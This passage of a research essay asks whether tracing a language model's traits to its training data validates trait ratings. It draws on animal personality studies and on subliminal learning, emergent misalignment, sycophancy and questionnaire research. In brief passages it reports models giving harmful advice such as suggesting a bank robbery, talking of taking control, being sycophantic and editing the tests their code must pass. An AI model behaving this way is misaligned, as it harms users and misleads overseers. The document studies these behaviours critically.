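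The students' preference also depended on the system prompt. They had learned from the numbers under Qwen's default system prompt, a short standing instruction identifying the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant. When the researchers replaced this with an empty prompt, none of the tenth generation's 180 answers mentioned an owl. The original teachers still mentioned one in 75% to 87% of their answers.

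Yet the students' activations were still shifted in the teachers' direction on every question, by a little over a quarter as much as the teachers' were. When the original model was steered with the average difference between a tenth-generation student and itself, it mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers with the empty prompt. The student had therefore kept something that could produce the behaviour, even where the student didn't show it.

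A positive internal reading doesn't necessarily indicate the owl trait, because the students' activations had also shifted along a decoy direction made by subtracting one dolphin direction from another. The steering result is more convincing, because directions from a lineage without the trait produced no owls.

The rates of decline apply only to these three lineages. The researchers had chosen two of the three random seeds because most of those teachers' answers passed the filter. Eight teachers that differed only in their seeds all mentioned owls every time, but the share of usable number sequences ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% across teachers. A fourth lineage, whose teacher mostly wrote text instead of numbers, lost the trait. These results cover one harmless preference in one model, and ten generations are too few to tell whether the preference would eventually disappear.

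### Is it an artefact of low-rank training?

Vo and colleagues trained every generation with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

$W_0$ is the table of original weights. $B$ and $A$ are two thin tables that training adjusts, and the rank $r$ determines how thin they are. $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

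Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the transfer of preferences from teacher to student models depends on the LoRA rank. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. Transfer was weaker at much lower or higher ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Changing the system prompt usually removed it too. In one test, students of a teacher that preferred wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of their answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

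Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with low-rank training, in three models, but they interpret this differently. They think any student trained on a steered teacher's output learns some of the steering, but that full fine-tuning makes this learning weaker and less consistent, so the preference may be too faint to notice.

Low-rank training clearly makes subliminal learning easier to see, but two other studies also observed it with full fine-tuning, so calling it an artefact of LoRA is too strong. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), Morgulis and Hewitt used a steering vector to give the teacher its trait, and the trait still passed to the student. Tang and colleagues observed transfer in a small Pythia model.

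The strength of transmission depends on the training method as well as the trait, which matters for a comparison with heritability. The 21.1% figure after ten generations could have been much lower with a different rank or with full fine-tuning.

### What a resemblance to the teacher establishes

In studies of captive apes, keepers rate the animals' personalities, and knowing the family tree can lead them to rate relatives as more alike than they are. A student model's preference for owls can be measured by searching its answers for the word "owl", so knowing which teacher it had doesn't affect the result. Researchers also decide which student learns from which teacher, and students don't acquire the preference from teachers that weren't given it. Resemblance between a trained student and its teacher is therefore much better evidence of causation than resemblance between a chimpanzee and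 its mother.

But *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training a student on a teacher's numbers can increase a related trait instead of the teacher's own. Nief and colleagues noticed that students of wolf-loving teachers often named the wolverine and students of dragonfly-loving teachers often liked bees, so a search for "wolf" or "dragonfly" would miss these answers.

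Something can pass from model to model without being a recognisable trait, much like the invented score for zest. Blank and colleagues steered some teachers with random vectors, which had no intended meaning, and the students learned those too.

A student's failure to acquire a trait is also weak evidence that its teacher lacks it. The teacher that mostly wrote text instead of numbers had as strong a preference for owls as the other teachers, but its students did not acquire that preference.

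Outside controlled experiments, it is often unclear why two models resemble each other. Two chatbots that flatter their users in the same way may share a base model or fine-tuning data, or one may have learned from the other's answers. Several of these causes are often present at once, just as related chimpanzees in the same zoo share both genes and surroundings. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to tell the causes apart.

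## Whether a known data source validates a trait

Suppose a developer published everything about its training data, and researchers could say exactly which examples made a chatbot flatter its users. They might then argue that the chatbot's high sycophancy rating is valid, as follows:

1. In animals, evidence about where a trait comes from supports ratings of the trait, because the evidence is independent of the raters.
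2. Tracing a model's trait to its training data is independent of the raters in the same way.
3. What the researchers trace to the data is the same thing that the rating measures.
4. The data affects the rating through one underlying disposition, not through many separate habits.

Therefore, tracing the trait to its data validates the rating.

### Independence from the rater in animals

If raters don't know the animals' pedigree, or which upbringing each animal was randomly assigned, their mistakes have no reason to follow either. Keepers often know part of the pedigree, but researchers can design studies around that. Body size is a harder problem, because ratings that tracked size would run in families whatever the raters knew. When ratings follow a pedigree or assignment unknown to the raters, the raters are unlikely to have imagined the pattern, but it's still unclear which characteristic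 of the animals they responded to. The first premise is true in this limited sense, and the same limit applies to models.

### Models that define, produce and grade a trait

Evidence from models looks even more independent than evidence from animals, because the judge cannot tell which copy of a model was trained on which data.

Language models often do several jobs in the same experiment, which complicates validation. In their study of bad advice, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to write the advice, trained copies of GPT-4o on it, and marked the results with a grader built on GPT-4o. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) looked for features behind the Big Five, the dimensions psychologists most often use to describe human personality (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). A language model helped select situations and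 wrote a high-trait and a low-trait reaction to each. A language model also made the first assessment of whether steering had changed the trait, although experts audited both the situations and the assessments.

Suppose the model that writes the training data associates malice with the way villains talk in films, and the judge does too. The change in the rating after training is then roughly

$$\Delta S = a\,\Delta M + b\,\Delta V$$

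where $\Delta M$ is the change in actual malice, $\Delta V$ is the change in villainous style, and $a$ and $b$ are how strongly the judge responds to each. With invented numbers, the data might raise villainous style by 10 points and leave malice unchanged, while the judge adds 0.6 points for each point of style. Copies trained on this data will score about 6 points higher than other copies, however often the researchers repeat the experiment. Assigning the data at random won't expose the mistake.

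Style plays the same role here as body size does in chimpanzees, but the risk is greater. Keepers' stereotypes don't affect how large chimpanzees grow, whereas in this example the same stereotype shaped both the data and the judge's scores.

A model-based test can agree closely with human judgments and still be unsound. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call for stronger evidence in research on humanlike misbehaviour such as deception and sycophancy. They examined a deception test that reportedly agreed with human judgments 97.1% of the time. In 18% of its scenarios, the prompt did not contain the facts needed to decide whether the model was lying. They also scored one set of answers several times, varying the judge model and whether an answer exactly on the threshold counted. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

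The test questions can have similar problems. In the pretraining study by Tice and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions and decided which action was misaligned. In one borderline question, an AI counts as misaligned if it obeys an instruction to keep its system prompt secret, although many developers would want it to obey. Over the whole set, GPT-5.2, from another developer, chose the action labelled misaligned less than 1% of the time. So the labels are rarely unusual, but the two models could still share assumptions.

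When language models both write the training data and judge the trait, the judge may share the writer's idea of the trait, even though it doesn't know which copy of the model received the data. Researchers can reduce this problem by taking one of the two jobs away from language models. The OpenAI team rewarded o3-mini for wrong answers instead of giving it written examples to copy, so no examples could pass on a writer's idea of a villain. The experiments on owls used a word search in place of the judge. Blinded human raters, like those who scored personal advice for Kumar and colleagues, can also help.

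### When self-descriptions change and conduct does not

The third premise looks safe in the simplest experiments, where researchers change the data and rate the model's answers, which change as a result. But it fails if people take a rating of one kind of behaviour to describe another.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six pretrained models with versions that had been further trained as assistants. On questionnaires, the assistants described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and their Big Five answers varied about 40% less. This links a change in self-description to a known stage of training, so it is a finding about the change's origin.

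They then tested whether 12 assistants behaved as they described themselves. The tests included a card game for risk-taking, a word-association test for social bias, and factual questions with confidence ratings for honesty. To measure sycophancy, they gave each assistant moral dilemmas and checked whether it changed its answer after a user disagreed. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction expected from research on humans, compared with 50% by chance.

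In another experiment, the researchers instructed the models to play an agreeable character, then used the models' scores to predict whether the instruction had been present. Each additional standard deviation of self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that it had been by about 52 (a regression coefficient of 3.95), compared with only 1.03 for sycophancy. With the instruction, the models rated themselves as much more agreeable but gave in to users about as often as before.

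This intervention was a prompt, so its results are only indirect evidence about training data. The comparison with humans may also be unfair, because a model could have stable traits that relate to behaviour differently than human traits do. The largest Qwen model matched the human pattern in 82% of cases, but one success among 12 models could be luck.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) addresses the worry about human traits with a 100-item questionnaire based on how language models behave. Self-descriptions still didn't match behaviour, except for verbosity, whether behaviour was rated by humans, rated by judge models or measured without a rater. According to the paper, checking self-descriptions only against judge models could produce a coherent picture that differs from human judgment, and adding more judge models wouldn't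 reveal the difference.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports a closer comparison, in which researchers turned the questionnaire statements into scenarios that require a choice. Across 25 models and four traits, a model's rank on the statements often did not predict its rank on the scenarios.

Self-descriptions can still predict a model's behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict what they do, according to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026). This required a fine-grained questionnaire, answered in the same session as the task. When the questionnaire and task were in separate sessions, the link with sycophancy disappeared, but the links with calibrated honesty and with a test of implicit bias remained. In a single session, a model may act in line with what it has just written about itself, but that would not explain the links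 that remained across sessions.

### Changing questionnaire scores through training text

In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) traced questionnaire scores to training text more directly. They continued pretraining Llama-3-8B separately on each of 11 equal-sized selections of text, then gave the resulting models a Big Five questionnaire with about 1,000 items. Court documents lowered openness from 3.13 to 2.77 on a five-point scale, and a mixture of medical papers and Wikipedia raised conscientiousness from 3.25 to 3.46. They conclude that exposure to different kinds of text gives models stable personality profiles.

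These scores are doubtful measures of personality. A model that chose among five answers at random would average 3.0, with a standard deviation of about 1.41. The original Llama averaged between 3.07 and 3.33 on the five traits, with standard deviations between 1.32 and 1.44, which is close to what random answers would produce. Extraversion fell in all 11 variants, which suggests that some of the change came from the additional training itself rather than the content of the text.

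The evidence for a specific source is also weak. Wang, Zhuang and Liu attribute extraversion partly to frequent commands and instructions in the training text. The mathematical selection had the highest share of such sentences, 12.1%, about twice that of the next highest. But the model trained on it scored 2.99 for extraversion, compared with 3.33 for the original model. They acknowledge the mismatch and suggest that phrases such as "we denote" made this model agreeable instead. Across the 11 variants, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.3 between the share of commands and extraversion, whereas their explanation predicts a positive correlation.

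Apart from the questionnaire, the only tests were of knowledge and reasoning, which can't show whether a model that describes itself as talkative is actually more talkative.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) gives another reason to distinguish self-description from conduct. It compared models before and after instruction tuning. The tuning strengthened value-specific patterns in their answers to a standard values questionnaire, but not when the researchers reworded the items to hide what each was about. Training may therefore have improved how the models respond to recognisable items without strengthening their values.

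*More Than Just Style* (2026) describes models trained towards one of two personality preferences, "feeling" or "thinking". Training towards feeling raised the share of feeling answers on a questionnaire by 9 to 20 percentage points in four models. A prompt describing the preference raised it by 31 to 48 points in the three models with results. The researchers used these scores only to check whether the training and the prompt had worked, and tested behaviour separately.

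*Deterministic AI Agent Personality Expression through Standard Psychological Diagnostics* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on an unusual set of conversations changed how it communicated but left its Big Five test results much the same.

None of this counts against ratings based on conduct, because judges who mark a chatbot's answers about money or politics are not relying on what it says about itself. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) derives traits from records of many tasks per model, which is closer to how field assistants get to know chimpanzees. The third premise is much more plausible for such ratings if the tested behaviour resembles the behaviour people care about. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that even good evidence of how training affects a model does not by itself support claims about deployment.

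### One disposition or many habits

If a model learned forty unrelated bad habits in training, we could call their average "malice", but it would be no more a trait than the invented score for zest. The fourth premise excludes such cases.

Steering supports treating a persona feature as a trait, because turning up the toxic persona feature changes a model's answers on many subjects. Zhang and colleagues also found a single feature for each Big Five trait that could shift a model's choices in either direction across varied everyday situations. The same features changed its performance on separate social tasks. The extraversion feature was active in 429 of 500 extraverted reactions and 110 of 500 introverted ones. It remained selective after a thorough rewording, at 446 and 148. The neuroticism feature depended more on wording, as the difference between its two counts fell from 274 to 151.

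But these results only show that one feature *can* affect many behaviours. Training data might change the same behaviours without acting through that feature, and Zhang and colleagues did not trace their features to any data.

The premise also makes a testable prediction. If every dataset acts through one disposition, and each behaviour depends on that disposition to a fixed degree, the effects of different datasets should differ only in size. Let $\Delta_{dk}$ be the effect of dataset $d$ on behaviour $k$:

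$$\Delta_{dk} = \lambda_k D_d \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \Delta_{11}\Delta_{22} = \Delta_{12}\Delta_{21}$$

Here $D_d$ is how much the dataset changes the disposition, and $\lambda_k$ is how strongly the behaviour depends on it. The invented numbers below, in percentage points, show a pattern that fits and one that doesn't.

| Training data | Harmful advice | Talk of taking control |
|---|---:|---:|
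| Bad advice | +30 | +10 |
| Insecure code, if there is one disposition | +15 | +5 |
| Insecure code, if there is more than one | +5 | +15 |

In the first two rows, 30 × 5 and 10 × 15 both equal 150. Using the last row instead gives 30 × 15 = 450 and 10 × 5 = 50.

Real grading scales have cut-offs that can distort these ratios. Even so, if both behaviours increase with a single disposition, the dataset that strengthens it more should produce at least as much of each. OpenAI's copies did not fit this pattern, because those trained on insecure code talked more about control, while those trained on bad advice gave more harmful advice.

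A defender of the premise can reply that harmful advice is what the second group had practised. Each copy might have the same general disposition plus some habits from its own training examples. To check this, researchers could exclude every behaviour that resembles the training examples and see whether the remaining effects are proportional.

Training may also weaken good behaviour without creating a bad disposition. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd material. Of the model's coherent answers, 5.88% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after training on toilet-related text. Unusual data of any kind may undo some of a model's earlier safety training. Control copies trained on correct advice can't rule this out, because correct advice isn't unusual.

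It is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Vetter and colleagues found misalignment in 23% of answers from a copy of the same model trained on harmful medical advice, although their judge was set up differently. Still, the fourth premise is doubtful for "misalignment" as a whole. It is more likely to hold for a narrower trait, such as a tendency to endorse whatever the user believes.

### Everything a model does has a source

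Even if all four premises held, finding a source might seem to show little about whether a trait is valid. Everything a model does depends somehow on its training, so both valid and invalid ratings will have sources in the data. Turkheimer's argument that nearly all traits are heritable raises the same problem for animals.

In an early example, *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022) used the same classifier to score the personality expressed in text by GPT-2, an early language model, and in a sample of the kind of web text it was trained on. The table shows how far apart the two sets of scores were, with 0 meaning identical.

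| Trait | GPT-2 without a prompt | GPT-2 prompted with questionnaire items |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreeableness | 0.102 | 0.205 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.077 | 0.427 |
| Extraversion | 0.048 | 0.630 |
| Emotional stability | 0.032 | 0.154 |
| Openness | 0.025 | 0.139 |

GPT-2's unprompted text closely resembles its training data, as pretraining is meant to ensure, so the two would probably have matched even if the "extraversion" score had really measured sentence length. Karra and colleagues regard the prompted text as a better guide to the model's own traits, since web text is mostly factual. Judged by the prompted text, GPT-2 did not simply inherit its extraversion from the data.

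Against the general objection, some sources are much more informative than others. A *specific* source raises the trait in question more than it raises other traits, and more than equally odd but harmless data does. Given the baselines from Gupta and colleagues, a misalignment rate of 6% after training on bad advice would be weak evidence that the advice is a specific source of misalignment.

A source predicted in advance is also more convincing than one found after the traits are scored. Wang, Zhuang and Liu measured five properties of each text selection and five traits, which makes 25 possible links. Even if none of them were real, about one would be expected to pass a 5% significance threshold by chance, so it is easy to find an explanation after seeing the scores.

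Finally, a *reversible* source lets researchers remove the trait by changing the data again. OpenAI's team did this by retraining the insecure-code copy on secure code.

### A model trained to tick extraverted answers

All three conditions can hold even when a model lacks the trait. For example, a developer could fine-tune a reserved chatbot only on questionnaire answers, where the correct answer is "very accurate" for statements about starting conversations and "very inaccurate" for statements about staying in the background. The chatbot would soon get the highest possible score for extraversion, even on statements it had not seen.

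We know exactly where this score came from. The effect is specific, since the other four traits stay the same. The researchers predicted it and can reverse it by training on the opposite answers. A feature for sociability might even become more active, because the statements describe sociable people. Yet in conversation, the chatbot is as reserved as before. It gives short answers, never starts a new subject and shows no more interest in company.

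Its score is not a valid measure of extraversion on either account. The causal account of Borsboom and colleagues requires extraversion to cause the answers, but the training changed the answers without creating any extraversion. On Cronbach and Meehl's account, the score is very strongly related to the training data but lacks the relations to behaviour that a theory of extraversion predicts.

Training a model to call itself extraverted might well make it act that way too, and researchers could find out by testing how it behaves in conversation. The evidence that the trait is valid would then come from that test, because the known source would only explain how the trait arose.

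The copy of GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to a user who wanted money. None of its training examples were about making money, so it can't have learned that answer directly, the way the imagined chatbot learned to tick boxes. Something more general must have changed. It may not have been malice, since a habit of talking like a villain could produce the same answer. But a score that reflects a change this broad is a better candidate for a trait rating than the imagined chatbot's score.

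In a similar experiment on extraversion, researchers would train a model to be outgoing in one setting, such as conversations about cooking, then test it in settings as different as planning a group project and comforting a stranger. They would need a control copy that went through the same procedure with no target trait, because the procedure itself could change the model's manner.

Existing studies of Big Five training don't always make this contrast. Karra and colleagues proposed fine-tuning models on people's written responses to situations designed to bring out a trait, but planned to evaluate the models by having them continue questionnaire statements. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026) also raises the possibility that fine-tuning on human writing only makes questionnaire answers less variable, which can make a model look as if it has a firm character.

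### Matching the claim to the evidence

Gupta and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim that people often confuse. A behavioural claim is about how often a model does something, in a given setting and according to a given judge. A functional claim is that the behaviour reliably has a further effect, such as misleading users. A causal-mechanistic claim is about why the behaviour occurs, and supporting it requires interventions and tests of other explanations.

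Changing the data and measuring the result can support a causal claim, and Gupta and colleagues count a training signal as a possible cause. But they also point out that a narrow causal claim can be supported without evidence of wider effects. Tracing can therefore mislead, because researchers may have strong evidence that the data raised a score but lack the good definition of malice they would need to claim that it made the model malicious.

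Their tests of deception probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, show a better way to check. They gave the probes text that contained falsehoods but no intent to deceive, such as obvious sarcasm or a translation of somebody else's lie, and the probes often classified it as deceptive. The toxic persona feature should be tested in a similar way, especially since a news report condemning sexist remarks was among the pages that most activated it. If the feature is equally active when a model translates a villain's speech and when it gives a user malicious advice, its name is too specific.

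Some researchers worry that demanding stronger evidence will delay action, as it did with tobacco. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring and further investigation, as long as nobody presents it as more than behavioural evidence. If a dataset raises a misalignment score, a developer could reasonably leave it out before knowing whether the cause is malice, sarcasm or a loss of safety training, but it would still be premature to call the score a measure of malice.

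### What models allow and what they lack

The thought experiment about ticking boxes is easy to run on models because researchers can train exact copies of a model on different data, which they can't do with a chimpanzee. They could train one copy to describe itself as extraverted and another to act extraverted in a few conversations, then compare how the two behave in new conversations.

Developers can also keep a complete record of a model's training data, in the order the model received it, whereas even field assistants who watched the Gombe chimpanzees for decades saw only part of what happened to each animal. Researchers can repeat the training with new random seeds to find out how much of a result is due to chance.

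Models lack a natural population, however. A chimpanzee's dominance rating can be compared with those of other chimpanzees, but when researchers create the models they compare, they also decide how much those models vary. This makes it hard to say whether a misalignment rate of 5% is high. Comparing models with people might help, but Gupta and colleagues cite a review in which eight of nine safety benchmarks had no human baseline. The studies of 25 models come closer to sampling a population, but models often share ancestors or training text, so 25 models may provide much less information than 25 unrelated animals.

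Raters who are independent of the training material are also hard to find. Pretraining text includes personality questionnaires, explanations of how to score them and many stories about sinister machines. A model may therefore have learned both the questionnaire items and which answers count as extraverted. Han and colleagues argue that such exposure isn't enough to make a model's self-descriptions match its behaviour, and their results support this. But these texts could still give the model, its judge and even human raters the same stereotypes.

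Unlike language models, chimpanzees can't imitate written descriptions of dominance. For models, the best substitute for an independent rater may be a record that requires little judgment, such as whether a program contains a known security flaw or whether the model edited the tests its code was supposed to pass.
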